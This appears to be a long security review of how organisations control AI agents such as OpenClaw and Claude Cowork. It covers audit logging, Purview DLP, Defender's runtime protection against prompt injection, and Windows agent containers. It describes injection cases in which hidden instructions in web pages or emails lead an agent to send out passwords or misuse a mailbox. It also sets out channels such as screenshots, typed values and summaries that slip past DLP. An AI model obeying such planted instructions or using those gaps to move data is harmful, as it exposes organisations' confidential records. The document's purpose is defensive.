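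This objection is correct about the products but doesn't refute the case for blocking. An organisation can keep Edge and switch off the AI features it doesn't want, if the vendor supplies the settings. It has to check those settings after updates, because an update can add an agent to an approved application. A rule that describes abilities, such as acting on signed-in websites without approval, would stay valid longer than a list of brand names.

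Security Boulevard also argues that a browser sidebar is no worse than an employee who pastes a confidential document into a chatbot. The comparison is fair for data loss, although the employee chooses what to paste. It doesn't hold for agents that take actions, since a chatbot in a separate tab can't submit a purchase order with the employee's login.

Both sides have products to sell. Many of the critics work for security vendors, and Security Boulevard's article recommends several such vendors, including Harmonic. Jamf and Zscaler sell the tools that enforce bans. Mogull's advice and the universities' notices are less likely to reflect a commercial interest, and they favour blocking OpenClaw, at least on ordinary work devices.

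### Changes in position during 2026

As of early December 2026, Gartner appears not to have publicly revised its browser note. Goss, a different analyst, called blocking or restricting agents "not a long-term solution", but was talking about agents in general, and the note's advice was itself "for now". Gartner's approach to OpenClaw has changed more visibly. *AI智能体与OpenClaw的安全风险与防御策略* (2026), Gartner's Chinese-language webinar from 11 May, included safe use of the agent as one of its three topics. Gartner still warned about misuse of permissions and uncontrolled actions.

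Singapore's government issued guidance on OpenClaw instead of banning it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) acknowledges "real productivity benefits" alongside serious risks, and refers readers to a case study by IMDA, the country's infocomm and media regulator, on how to experiment with OpenClaw responsibly. The case study recommends least-privilege access and warns users that they must supply many of the safeguards themselves. Helsinki's notice, dated the same day, 28 May, sets no end date for its ban. Its conditions for research are close to Singapore's advice, however, so the two differ mostly over whether ordinary staff should be able to try the software.

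The main technical change came in June. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), OpenClaw can now run on Windows inside Microsoft Execution Containers, which limit the files and websites an agent can reach. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said "you can totally run OpenClaw inside your company now", according to TechYes' *Microsoft makes it more secure to run OpenClaw on Windows* (2026). Microsoft, however, described the containers as an early preview.

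The contained version addresses only some of the reasons for the bans. It can keep the agent away from files on the laptop, but if an employee connects the agent to a work mailbox, a hidden instruction in an email can still lead it to misuse that mailbox. An organisation that permits the contained version must also keep blocking the ordinary one, which is still free to download. Its detection tools would then need to tell the two versions apart, which is harder than searching for the agent's name.

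## Syracuse University's review of Claude Cowork

Syracuse University already paid for the product that contained Claude Cowork, whereas people could install OpenClaw without asking the organisations that banned it. According to the university's *A True Partnership*, more than 30,000 students, faculty and staff received access to Claude Enterprise in September 2025. After Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026, the university's Information Technology Services (ITS) reviewed it, kept it disabled for everyone and published six reasons for doing so. By early August ITS had reversed the decision, although Anthropic had resolved only some of the six problems.

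### The six reasons

Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*, last updated in February 2026, calls the lack of an audit log the most critical concern. Cowork activity didn't appear in Anthropic's audit logs, data exports or Compliance API, which customers' compliance staff use to retrieve records of how people use Claude. In its documentation, Anthropic told organisations that needed audit trails "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads". A university has to be able to investigate who opened a student's records, but if a grade list had leaked, the university's IT department would have had no central record of whether Cowork had read it.

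ITS also objected that Cowork stored its conversation history only on the user's computer, outside the university's retention rules. Private information about a disciplinary case could stay on a laptop for years after it should have been deleted, or a technician could wipe the machine and destroy evidence the university needed.

The third reason was Cowork's access to files. It could read, change and permanently delete anything in a connected folder, and ITS doubted that users would understand how much access they were granting. An academic adviser who connected a whole documents folder to tidy it up might give Cowork access to years of student records.

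The next risk was prompt injection. An admissions office opens documents from thousands of strangers, and any of those documents could contain hidden instructions. Under the same heading, ITS mentioned cases of Cowork accidentally deleting files, but that is a separate risk because it doesn't require an attacker.

The remaining two reasons concerned the product's maturity. Cowork had a single switch for the whole organisation, so ITS couldn't give it to a few trained staff without also giving it to every student. ITS also couldn't centrally manage plugins, the add-on packages that extend Cowork. Anthropic still called Cowork a "research preview", which meant its safety mechanisms and features could change significantly.

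ITS offered three alternatives: the ordinary Claude chatbot, Claude Code, and the API for people who write their own programs. With the chatbot, users choose which files to upload, and Claude can't change anything on the computer. The other two required a premium seat. As of June 2026, the university didn't provide premium seats to students, according to its FAQ page, *Claude*.

Claude Code was an odd alternative to Cowork, since it also changes local files and runs commands. ITS distinguished the two by saying that "enterprise audit infrastructure" covered Claude Code. However, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* later described the extension as closing a gap for both products, so ITS may have had a less complete record of Claude Code than its page suggested.

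### The reversal

Syracuse University (2026) announced in its 6 August newsletter that Claude Enterprise users could now access Cowork. The 14 July newsletter didn't list Cowork among its topics, so ITS probably opened access between those dates.

Users have to watch a training video and then request access. Access usually arrives within about an hour, according to Glennon in *They're Here! Meet Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. Given such a short wait, ITS probably doesn't examine what each person plans to do with the agent.

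Syracuse University's *Claude Code and Claude Cowork Now Available* doesn't explain what happened to ITS's six objections. It emphasises that Anthropic doesn't train its models on university data, though training on university data had not been one of those objections. Other universities remained more cautious. Seattle University still classed Cowork as high-risk in August 2026.

### The findings in late 2026

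| Finding | State in February 2026 | State in late 2026 | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit coverage | No Cowork activity in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API | The Compliance API returns session transcripts on Enterprise plans | Session transcripts omit images and don't show what happened on the device |
| Local history | Only on the user's computer, outside retention rules | Still on the computer for local sessions, but Anthropic also keeps a transcript | Administrators can't centrally delete the history on the computer |
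| Access to files | Read, change and delete in any connected folder | Much the same, though administrators can limit folders on managed devices | Users can still connect a permitted folder that contains sensitive records |
| Prompt injection | A risk that Anthropic acknowledged | Anthropic has blocked the upload route from the January demonstration but still calls the risk "non-zero" | No complete fix |
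| Administrative control | One switch for everyone | Access by group on Enterprise plans, and central control of plugins | Owners can't restrict who creates projects |
| Research preview | Yes | No, since April | Some features are in beta, including computer use |

For an Enterprise customer such as Syracuse, Anthropic has largely resolved the last two findings and partly resolved the first two. Files and prompt injection remain serious concerns. The result would be less favourable for a Team customer, because Team plans don't offer access by group or transcripts through the Compliance API.

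Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* introduced role-based access in April. Administrators sort users into groups, by hand or from the organisation's existing identity system, and give each group a role that sets which Claude features its members can use. They can also restrict individual connector tools for the whole organisation, for example by letting Claude read from a service but not write to it. They can choose which plugins are compulsory or hidden for each group.

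Syracuse had only a single switch in February, so it couldn't have granted access on request. But a role only determines whether someone may use Cowork. It doesn't reduce the number of student records accessible through that person's files and logins.

ITS covers part of that risk with advice. Syracuse University's *Claude, for everyone at Syracuse* tells users not to let the Chrome extension operate systems full of student records or personnel files. The June FAQ allows all classes of university data in Claude when users sign in with their university account. Staff may therefore show Claude student records but shouldn't let it operate the system that stores them. The distinction is sensible because a mistake in that system could change the official record, but the advice only works if each user remembers it.

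As of June, ITS had also disabled network access for code that Claude runs, because such code could send university data to an outside address. This setting doesn't restrict the browser or connectors in any Cowork deployment.

### Transcripts and how long they last

Anthropic creates the transcript of a local session on its own servers as requests arrive from the laptop, so nothing extra has to run on the laptop and wiping it doesn't erase the transcript. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes a record of the user's prompts, Claude's replies, and the tool calls with their results. Anthropic captures sessions only if the organisation has enabled the Compliance API, and sessions that ended before capture began aren't listed, so an organisation should enable the API before anyone starts using Cowork.

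Anthropic keeps these local transcripts for six years unless the organisation has set its own limit for conversations, which then applies instead. Syracuse's FAQ gives a two-year retention period for Claude data, so the university's Cowork transcripts are probably kept for two years as well. Cloud transcripts have no default limit, but a cloud session that Claude starts from a chat is deleted with that chat.

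A 30-day window applies only to organisations that have enabled the settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Anthropic's help page for administrators mentions it in a paragraph about local storage, where readers could easily mistake it for a general rule. Organisations under this limit need to export transcripts at least monthly to keep a longer record.

Shortening the retention period can also affect an investigation, because the Compliance API immediately stops returning older activity. Lengthening it doesn't bring back content that has already expired.

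The session history on the laptop is a separate copy. Administrators can use the Compliance API to retrieve the content but not to delete the session. Syracuse lets people install the desktop app on personal computers, but its *AI Guidelines* prohibit storing confidential data, including student records, on a personal device. If an employee uses a local Cowork session on a personal computer to summarise student records, the session history may store that data there even if the employee never downloads a file.

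### Why event streaming isn't an audit log

OpenTelemetry is a standard format for sending records of a program's activity to a monitoring system. While the agent works, Cowork can use it to report events to a collector, a server that the customer runs. The security team can then set an alert for unusual behaviour instead of retrieving a transcript afterwards. Both Team and Enterprise plans support this, but Cowork sends no events to the collector until an administrator enters its address.

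According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the events cover prompts, tool calls, connected folders, errors and approval decisions. All events triggered by the same prompt share an identifier, so an investigator can reconstruct what Claude did in response.

Anthropic nevertheless warns that OpenTelemetry "doesn't replace audit logging for compliance purposes". The help page doesn't give a reason, but the technical documentation suggests several:

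- Current versions of the desktop app leave out the text of prompts, replies and tool inputs unless the organisation turns on content capture through its device management system.
- Sessions that start on the web or a phone never include this content, and neither do scheduled tasks in the cloud.
- For the result of a tool call, Cowork sends only details such as its size and whether it succeeded. The events may show that Claude opened a file of grades but not what Claude read in it.
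- Events from a local session normally travel over the laptop's own connection. If the laptop can't reach the collector, the record may be incomplete.

Cloud sessions send events from Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic requires a collector reachable from the public internet. An organisation that keeps its monitoring systems on an internal network would have to expose a collector, with authentication, or do without those events.

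### What an audit record must contain

Suppose an employee in a registrar's office asks Claude to correct one student's address in a records system open in Chrome. The next day another student's address is wrong. To find out why, an investigator needs to know who asked, what the agent saw, what it did, who approved it and which account it used.

| Question | Compliance API transcript of a Cowork session | OpenTelemetry events |
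|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | User ID and, for current members, an email address in the session list | Account ID and email address |
| What did the agent see? | Text from tool results, but no images | Metadata about tool results |
| What did it do? | Tool calls and their inputs | Tool names and outcomes; inputs if content capture is on |
| Who approved it? | No separate approval record | Whether the user or an existing permission allowed each action |
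| Under which account? | The user's Claude account | The user's Claude account |

The missing images are the most serious gap for an agent that operates a screen. A transcript might show where Claude clicked, but without the screenshot an investigator can't tell which student's page was open or which button was there. Text that Claude read from the page may provide this information, although the API cuts each long text result to 10,000 bytes unless the investigator requests more.

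Even a complete transcript wouldn't prove that the address changed. Anthropic notes that local transcripts show what Claude was asked and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device". The investigator would have to compare the time of the click with the records system's log. That log would list the employee whether the employee or Claude made the change. If the employee was also editing records at the time, the logs might not show which of them made the mistake.

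Approvals need similar care because an event can show that the automated check allowed an action, or that an earlier permission covered it, without a person having reviewed and agreed to that action. An investigator who treats these events as human review would overestimate how closely the employee supervised the work.

Scheduled cloud tasks make it harder to establish who started a run, because the Compliance API lists an agent as the owner and records the person in a separate field. Searching cloud sessions by user ID leaves out every session that an agent owns, so an investigator has to search the whole organisation's sessions and then check that field.

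Computer use is available to business customers only in the unified experience, whose chats come through a different part of the Compliance API. Before relying on this record, an organisation should run a short screen-based task, export the chat and check whether it includes the screenshots.

A fuller record also creates a privacy problem, especially at a university where many users are students. Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or personal data in transcripts. Syracuse University's *AI Data and Privacy* tells users that authorised IT staff can access data on the university's AI platforms under its acceptable use policy. People who can retrieve Cowork transcripts may see material from student records that they couldn't open directly, so access to the transcripts needs to be restricted at least as tightly as access to the records.

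### Health data

None of Syracuse's six reasons concerns health data, but a university with a clinic or medical research programme would have to consider it. Under HIPAA, a vendor that handles protected health information for a covered organisation needs a contract called a business associate agreement (BAA).

On Anthropic's HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan, Cowork is off by default. An owner can turn it on, but the business associate agreement (BAA) doesn't cover it until the Primary Owner, the organisation's most senior administrator, applies a particular configuration. Anthropic warns customers not to use health information with Cowork before then. The configuration brings local Cowork sessions under the BAA, makes cloud sessions and the built-in browser unavailable, and can't be undone.

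Cowork's availability in the app therefore does not mean that staff may use it with patient data. According to Anthropic, the BAA also covers only the organisation that accepted it and excludes beta features. A university with several Claude organisations needs to check each one.

### How long a review lasts

Two of Syracuse's six findings went out of date within about two months, when Anthropic ended the research preview and introduced access by group. Anyone who read only the February page would conclude that Cowork was still disabled. PromptArmor counted more than 100 alerts about changes to Claude between January and June 2026. Many were probably minor, but Syracuse's Data Governance Committee reviews the university's AI guidelines only once a year.

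The findings that became outdated were about missing features, which a vendor can add in one release. The findings about files and prompt injection lasted longer because they follow from how the agent works. A review would stay useful longer if it recorded which event should prompt reviewers to revisit each finding. ITS did something close to this for network access, which it would consider enabling if Anthropic provided a secure way to allow limited connections. It could have done the same for the audit log by listing the records it would need before enabling Cowork.

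Approvals also go out of date as products change. Syracuse opened access in the summer, before Enterprise customers had the unified experience or computer use, so it can't have assessed either when it made that decision. ITS can still decide separately whether to turn computer use on.

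## Microsoft's data loss prevention and detection tools for agents on employee devices

Syracuse University relies partly on its staff to remember which records Claude may see and which systems it shouldn't operate. Data loss prevention (DLP) software is supposed to enforce such rules automatically, and many organisations already run it on their laptops. Microsoft's version is part of Purview, its set of tools for protecting and governing data. Purview handles uploaded files and pasted text fairly well, but an agent that operates the screen also moves data as images and keystrokes, which are much harder to inspect.

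As of early December 2026, Purview's controls for Microsoft's own AI assistants are mostly finished, but those for other companies' agents on employee devices are mostly in preview or only announced. Microsoft Defender, a separate product, can block some hostile instructions before a local agent acts on them.

### How DLP recognises sensitive data

Endpoint DLP runs on the device itself. Its simplest method is to look for patterns. Most payment card numbers have 16 digits, and the last digit is used to check the others. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10. In the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the unchanged digits add up to 8 and the doubled ones to 22, for a total of 30. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

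About one in ten random numbers passes this check, so the software usually also looks for nearby words such as "expiry". These words matter even more for US social security numbers, which have no check digit.

An exact data match compares content with an organisation's real records. The organisation supplies a table of values, such as customers' account numbers, scrambled so that nobody can easily read them back. The software scrambles the values it finds in a document in the same way and looks for matches. This causes fewer false alarms than searching for a general pattern, because a number that only looks like an account number won't match.

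Fingerprinting recognises standard documents. For instance, the software records the text pattern of a blank loan application and can then identify copies that customers have filled in. A person or an automatic rule can also attach a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", to a file. DLP can act on the label without analysing the contents, but only if the file has a label.

The software checks data that passes through channels such as USB drives, browser uploads, the clipboard and printing. Some products also control screen capture. Purview added FTP and SFTP file transfers to these channels on managed Windows devices, according to Information security and compliance's *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026), a specialist's monthly summary from November. When content matches a rule, DLP can record the event, block it but let the employee override the block, or block it outright.

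### Four routes out of the device

Suppose the finance employee has a spreadsheet with a Confidential label that lists the names, account numbers, card numbers and credit limits of 300 customers. The employee asks a screen-operating agent to enter some of these customers' details on a credit insurer's website. The data could leave the laptop in four ways.

If the agent uploads the spreadsheet in a supported browser, endpoint DLP can read the file's label and contents and compare the destination with a list of sites. This works the same way whether the employee or the agent clicks the upload button. The outcome may be different if the agent's desktop app opens the file from a connected folder and sends the contents to the AI vendor, because no browser upload takes place. Purview can stop particular programs from opening sensitive files, but the organisation must then either block the app from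 the spreadsheet altogether or let it read the file, after which the organisation can't easily track the contents.

Purview's check on pasted text is more limited. It examines the clipboard at the moment of pasting and ignores the label on the source file, according to *Fix Purview DLP Paste to Browser Blocks on AI Sites* (Bertram, 2026), which draws on Microsoft's documentation. A suitable rule would catch the card numbers, but a rule that relied on an exact data match would miss the account numbers, because Purview doesn't use exact matches, or classifiers trained on examples, for pastes into a browser. Microsoft describes this as deliberate. The check also misses text that the agent puts into the page without using the clipboard.

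The screenshot is the most difficult of the four. The agent's client often sends it to the model without saving an image file or using the clipboard. The spreadsheet's label is attached to the file, so the screenshot doesn't carry it. Purview's endpoint DLP can read text in images through optical character recognition (OCR), but it has to intercept the image first. An image sent directly from the client's memory over an encrypted connection doesn't pass through the channels DLP normally checks.

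Typing also avoids the clipboard and the file system. When the agent types a card number into the insurer's form, the browser receives keystrokes that look much like the employee's own. A product that checks the form on submission could still find the number. But the agent may submit one customer at a time, so the product might let each submission through if its rule applies only to ten or more card numbers, a common way to reduce false alarms.

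An agent can also rewrite the data before sending it. It might tell the insurer that the company's three largest customers are close to their credit limits. That sentence is confidential, but it contains no card number or label and may not resemble any fingerprinted document. A human employee could write the same sentence, but an agent can summarise hundreds of files in minutes. Ordinary DLP checks only what the summary contains, while information-flow control, as in the Flowsh experiment, would apply the spreadsheet's restrictions to it.

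### Encrypted traffic and approved programs

Microsoft's *Close the gaps* (August 2026) recommends combining endpoint DLP with two other products. One checks content inside Edge for Business, the work version of Microsoft's browser. The other inspects network traffic that passes through Microsoft's Global Secure Access or a similar service from another company.

| Layer | What it covers in the spreadsheet example | What it leaves out |
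|---|---|---|
| Endpoint DLP | Browser uploads, pastes and copies to USB drives, even when the laptop is offline | The contents of a desktop app's encrypted messages to its vendor |
| Browser Data Security | Prompts, uploads and form submissions in Edge for Business | Desktop programs and browsers where it doesn't run |
| Network Data Security | Traffic from desktop apps and add-ins, and content coming back from AI services | Traffic that takes another route, and copies that never leave the device |

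The browser layer is best suited to checking typed values because it can check a form before submission. It does not cover an agent that works in its own built-in browser, so an organisation could require the agent to use Edge for sensitive sites, if the agent supports Edge.

The network layer is the best fit for screenshots, but its classification tools are less advanced than those of endpoint DLP. Microsoft says endpoint DLP has the deepest classification, including exact matches, fingerprinting and OCR. However, Microsoft also acknowledges that endpoint DLP cannot open an add-in's encrypted call to its vendor. An agent's desktop app sends the same kind of traffic, so endpoint DLP may not receive the screenshot. Before relying on network inspection, an organisation should send a test screenshot through it and check whether the text in the picture triggers a rule.

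Network inspection also affects people who never use an agent. Purview is moving towards inspecting traffic to all websites. The November summary advises security chiefs to agree on privacy with works councils early.

Even full inspection can't decide whether every upload is safe, because the organisation has approved some of the traffic. The agent needs to send screenshots to its vendor, so a rule that blocks every picture containing customer data would stop the agent whenever the spreadsheet is open. Many organisations would exempt the approved app instead. The exemption covers harmful uploads as well as useful ones, as the egress allowlist did in the January file theft. It's safer to keep the exemption but restrict which files the employee may open while the agent works.

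### What Purview offers for AI assistants and agents

Purview's most complete controls apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot (the assistant built into Office), the related Copilot Chat, and Microsoft's own agent, Copilot Cowork. Anthropic's Claude Cowork is a separate product, and a rule for one doesn't restrict the other.

| Control | Applies to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse prompts with sensitive data, or leave out the web search | Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot Chat and Copilot Cowork | Generally available |
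| Keep labelled files and emails out of answers | The same three products | Generally available |
| Ignore emails from outside the organisation | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | Preview, as of June |
| Scan files that users upload or link in prompts | Copilot prompts | Announced, not yet in preview |
| Keep unlabelled sensitive files and emails out of answers | Copilot Cowork | Planned for January 2027 |
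| Show who used Claude, when, and with what kinds of content | Claude Enterprise | Preview, as of May |
| DLP for local agents | Agents on employee devices | Announced in November |

Microsoft put the prompt control into preview in November 2025 and scheduled general availability from late March 2026 (Microsoft, 2025). It then made its data protections for Copilot Cowork generally available in June. In each policy, administrators must choose whether to have Copilot refuse the prompt, which leaves the employee without an answer, or to block only the web search. *Stop Copilot Web Searches from Leaking Sensitive Data* (Bertram, 2026) explains that with the second option, the employee still gets an answer from internal files. This option keeps card numbers away from an outside search service but lets Copilot process them.

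According to *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026), the control on labelled files stops Copilot from using a file's contents in an answer but still lets the employee open the file. This helps when an old project group gives someone more access than they need. But the rule applies only to Copilot, so the employee could open the same file in Excel and let another company's agent take a screenshot.

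Encryption gives wider protection. A label can encrypt a file and withhold the right to extract its text, which stops Copilot from summarising it anywhere. Microsoft's definition of this right includes screen captures, so Office can also hide the document from ordinary capture tools on Windows. However, employees can't copy from the file either. This may be too strict for the customer spreadsheet, since someone has to enter its data elsewhere, but it could suit board papers or the salary sheet.

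The control on outside email is meant to prevent prompt injection rather than data loss. If Copilot never reads an outside email, instructions hidden in it can't affect Copilot's answers. The control would be difficult for a sales team, which works largely through outside email.

Microsoft also has controls for agents that organisations build themselves. It can block sensitive data before it reaches an agent made in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. Microsoft (2026) wrote in June that Purview's DLP policies can inspect the parameters of an agent's tool calls and block sensitive outgoing data. Tool calls are easier to inspect than screen use because a call to send an email states the recipient and the text in separate fields, while the same email sent through the screen is a series of clicks and keystrokes that DLP would have to piece together.

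Purview offers less for local agents so far. At its Ignite conference on 17 November, Microsoft (2026) listed sensitive data protection among its new capabilities for local agents. Information security and compliance's *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that most of the Ignite capabilities enter public preview in January 2027. It advises security chiefs to use the time before then to decide which agents to permit and which types of data must never be sent in a prompt or tool call. An organisation that deploys a local agent in December shouldn't count on this protection.

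The Claude Enterprise connection gives the security team a record in Purview of how people use Claude. The record can help them find misuse but not block it.

### Documented failures

In the best-known failure, Microsoft's Copilot Chat began summarising emails labelled confidential in January 2026, even in organisations whose DLP policies prohibited this. Microsoft attributed the failure to a code error that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and began rolling out a fix in February. It said nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see.

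That limits the harm, because people were mostly getting summaries of their own messages, but the fault still matters. The organisations had configured the policy to keep certain content away from the model, and the model processed it anyway. Their settings were correct, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. Microsoft controlled the label, the policy and the assistant, so enforcement will probably be harder when another company makes the agent.

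An organisation could detect a similar fault by keeping copies of a labelled email containing a made-up project name in several folders and regularly asking Copilot about the project. The test takes minutes and checks what Copilot does rather than what the policy page shows.

Other failures come from settings that look correct but don't stop pastes. Purview has one list of websites for file uploads and another, called sensitive service domain groups, for pastes. An administrator who adds an AI site only to the first list will block uploads but not pastes. Bertram found an unresolved case on Microsoft's support forum in which Purview blocked uploads but attributed each paste to a fallback rule that allowed it. An organisation on the cheaper Microsoft 365 E3 plan can also create a paste rule and see it listed as active, but Purview won't inspect any pastes without an E5 plan or add-on.

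Some gaps are known limits of the product. Copilot may still cite a labelled file that it can't summarise, and a title such as "Redundancy plan, March" can reveal confidential information by itself. As of 1 December, DLP also didn't scan files that employees uploaded to or linked in a prompt, so they could bypass the control by accident. Microsoft has announced a preview to close this gap.

The control also depends heavily on labels. A rule about Confidential files does nothing in a folder where nobody has labelled anything. WindowsForum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to address this for Copilot Cowork by excluding unlabelled files and emails that Purview has already classified as sensitive. Microsoft estimates January 2027 for both the preview and general availability, which would leave customers little time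 to test the change before its full release.

Release dates in the documentation can also be too early. The November summary listed a feature for limiting Copilot policies to one department as generally available that month, but the December edition still listed it as a preview.

### Defender's runtime protection

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, the company's EDR product, has a feature called AI agent runtime protection that checks for hostile instructions coming in to an agent, while DLP checks for sensitive data being sent out. The feature can help against an injection that makes an agent delete files without sending anything, which DLP would not detect. It isn't designed to catch an agent that sends the wrong file by mistake.

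The original version uses "hooks", points in the agent loop where the agent's maker lets another program inspect what is happening and intervene. Defender scans three things:

1. The employee's prompt, when it reaches the agent.
2. Each tool call, before the agent carries it out.
3. The tool's response, such as the contents of a file or web page, before the agent acts on it.

In Microsoft's example, a programmer asks a coding agent a question, and the agent opens a documentation page to answer it. The page contains hidden instructions to read a file where programmers often keep passwords and send the contents to an outside address. Defender detects the injection and blocks the agent's next action, so the passwords stay on the device.

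Defender's runtime protection doesn't monitor the agent continuously between these points. If the agent starts a script that seems harmless, other parts of Defender have to detect what the script does later.

The feature can be off, in Audit mode or in Block mode. *Securing AI Agents With Runtime Protection Using Microsoft Defender And Intune* (Nair, 2026) noted in October that it is off by default. In Audit mode, Defender reports a suspected injection but lets the agent continue. In Block mode, Defender stops the action and notifies the employee in both the agent's window and a Windows notification.

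Microsoft recommends starting in Audit mode on a few devices and reviewing the alerts for one to two weeks. This is sensible, because a false alarm in Block mode interrupts someone's work. But Audit mode only records the attack and does not stop it. Microsoft classes these alerts as "informational", so a busy security team may not look at them until after the passwords have been stolen. The trial period should therefore have an end date.

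The feature became generally available on Windows in November for customers with Defender for Endpoint Plan 2, according to *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026). Microsoft wrote at launch that the feature covered only two products, Claude Code and GitHub's command-line version of Copilot. The November list is longer and divides the products by method.

| Method | Products covered in November 2026 |
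|---|---|
| Agent-native protection | Claude Code, Claude Desktop, GitHub Copilot CLI, the GitHub Copilot app, and the Copilot and Claude Code extensions for the VS Code editor |
| Network-based protection | OpenClaw, Ollama Desktop, ChatGPT Classic and ChatGPT Desktop |

Agent-native protection works inside the agent loop and can connect an instruction to the action that follows. Network-based protection presumably has to rely on the agent's traffic, which would let Microsoft cover products without suitable hooks. The two methods may therefore detect different things, so a successful test on Claude Code may not apply to OpenClaw.

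The inclusion of Claude Desktop should help users of Claude Cowork, which runs in that app, but it doesn't mean every Cowork task is protected. A program on the laptop can't inspect every step of a cloud session. When Claude operates the screen, the tool returns a screenshot. Microsoft's preview documentation lists files, web pages, code repositories and tool output as sources of injection, but doesn't mention text inside images. A security team can test whether Defender detects such text by putting a harmless hidden instruction in a picture, opening it on the screen and checking for an alert.

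Microsoft's documentation gives no figures for how many injections the feature catches or how often it raises a false alarm. The research on adaptive attacks against filters is a reason for caution. Miller (2026) judged in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, an analyst report from June, that the feature would help protect a "narrow but important range" of agents. The range has since grown, but it still consists mainly of coding tools and chat apps.

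Microsoft is also connecting Intune's inventory of agents to its sign-in rules, so that a laptop with an unapproved agent can lose access to company data.

### Whether older DLP tools are blind to agents

Security vendors often argue that existing DLP can't protect against agents. Darinor's *How AI Agents Exfiltrate Data* (2026), a typical example, argues that companies built their DLP to stop people from copying files to USB drives or pasting passwords into personal email, and that it can't stop an agent that reads a thousand documents, summarises the sensitive ones and sends the summary through a tool call. Darinor offers assessments, so it benefits if readers believe their current tools are inadequate.

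Microsoft's documentation supports much of the argument, and Microsoft has less reason to exaggerate its own product's faults. The documentation confirms that endpoint DLP can't open an add-in's encrypted calls and that exact matching doesn't work on pasted content. But Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since its answer to the first problem is for customers to buy the browser and network layers as well. Bertram's tutorials and the monthly Purview summaries are more independent, and they confirm that labelled files can still reach Copilot through uploads.

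But "blind" is too strong, because DLP can stop an agent from uploading a file through a supported browser or copying it to a USB drive, which are the same channels a person uses. Darinor's claim that an agent isn't an endpoint or a browser tab is also misleading for local agents. They run as programs on an endpoint and often work in a browser tab, so the organisation has some places to intervene. The claim is much more accurate for screenshots, typed values and summaries, where older DLP has little to recognise or never receives the data.

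None of this evidence measures how much an agent could get past a particular organisation's DLP. The organisation can test this with a spreadsheet of invented customers and valid test card numbers. The security team asks the agent to upload the file, paste from it, summarise it, and read it from the screen and type it into a form on a test site, then checks which attempts Purview logged and which it blocked. The team should repeat the test after each major update to the agent or to Purview. Microsoft is improving Purview's built-in detectors for sensitive data, which will change what existing rules match, according to the December summary.

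## Separate accounts and containers for agents in Windows

DLP and Defender inspect what an agent handles, but the agent still has all of the employee's rights. If they miss something, the damage depends on what the employee's account can reach. Since late 2025, Microsoft has been adding controls to Windows that limit what an agent can reach: separate accounts for agents, and containers that restrict which files and sites an agent's programs can use. The containers became generally available in October 2026, but so far they suit coding tools better than agents that work by clicking on a screen.

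### Whose rights the agent uses

Windows grants access by account. Every program an employee starts receives an access token, which records the employee's account and its groups. When a program tries to open a file, Windows compares the token with the file's access control list, which lists the accounts and groups that may read or change the file. An agent that the employee starts normally carries the same token as the employee's spreadsheet program, so it can open the same files, and the logs show the same account name for both.

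This arrangement is a form of delegated access, in which a person lends an agent their own rights. Delegation can be partial, as when an employee lets an online service read their calendar but not their mail. However, an agent that operates the screen in a signed-in session usually gets all of the user's rights.

The alternative is to give the agent its own account, with only the rights it has been granted. Logs can then list the agent separately. The organisation has to create the account, decide what it may reach and close it when the work ends. If several people share one agent, its account may have rights that some of them lack, so a junior clerk could ask the agent to open a salary sheet that the clerk can't open. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) includes the principle that an agent must never have more permissions than the person who started it. The organisation has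 to apply the same rule to any of its own file servers and business applications that the agent can access.

Delegated access still makes sense for personal tasks, such as sorting an employee's mailbox, where the agent needs to see what the employee sees. For these cases, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an agent that runs in the employee's session while Windows tags its processes and tokens. The tags help an investigator distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's. They don't remove any of the agent's rights, so Microsoft combines them with containers and filters on file and network access.

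### The agent workspace

Microsoft announced its first attempt at a separate account for agents, the agent workspace, in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025). The workspace was for Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls in Windows programs. The agent ran under a standard account, without administrator rights, and in its own Windows session with its own desktop. Windows already used sessions to let two people stay signed in to one computer. In early versions, an employee who tried to shut down while the agent was active could see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC".

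The separate session limited what the agent could see and do on the employee's desktop. An email that popped up there would not normally appear in the agent's screenshots. A browser in the agent's session should also have started without the employee's logins, because browsers keep cookies in each user's profile.

File access was less precise. In the October design, the agent could use common folders such as Documents and Downloads from the start. By December 2025, Windows asked for consent by default, and the employee could choose to allow access always, decide each time or never allow it. The choice covered six folders together (Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos) and let the agent both read and change files. An employee who wanted help with one invoice therefore exposed everything in Documents. It would have been safer to put the invoice in a folder outside those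 six and share only that folder with the agent's account, as people do with other users of the same computer.

The agent could also open any folder that all signed-in users could open, and any application installed for all users. Administrators who wanted tighter limits had to install applications for particular users.

The workspace was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on, which enabled it for every user of the device. Microsoft warned that hostile content in a document or on the screen could override the agent's instructions and lead to "data exfiltration or malware installation". A separate account reduces what a misled agent can reach, but it doesn't make the model better at recognising such content.

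In December 2025 the workspace was still a preview for Windows Insiders, people who test unfinished versions of Windows.

### Two kinds of container

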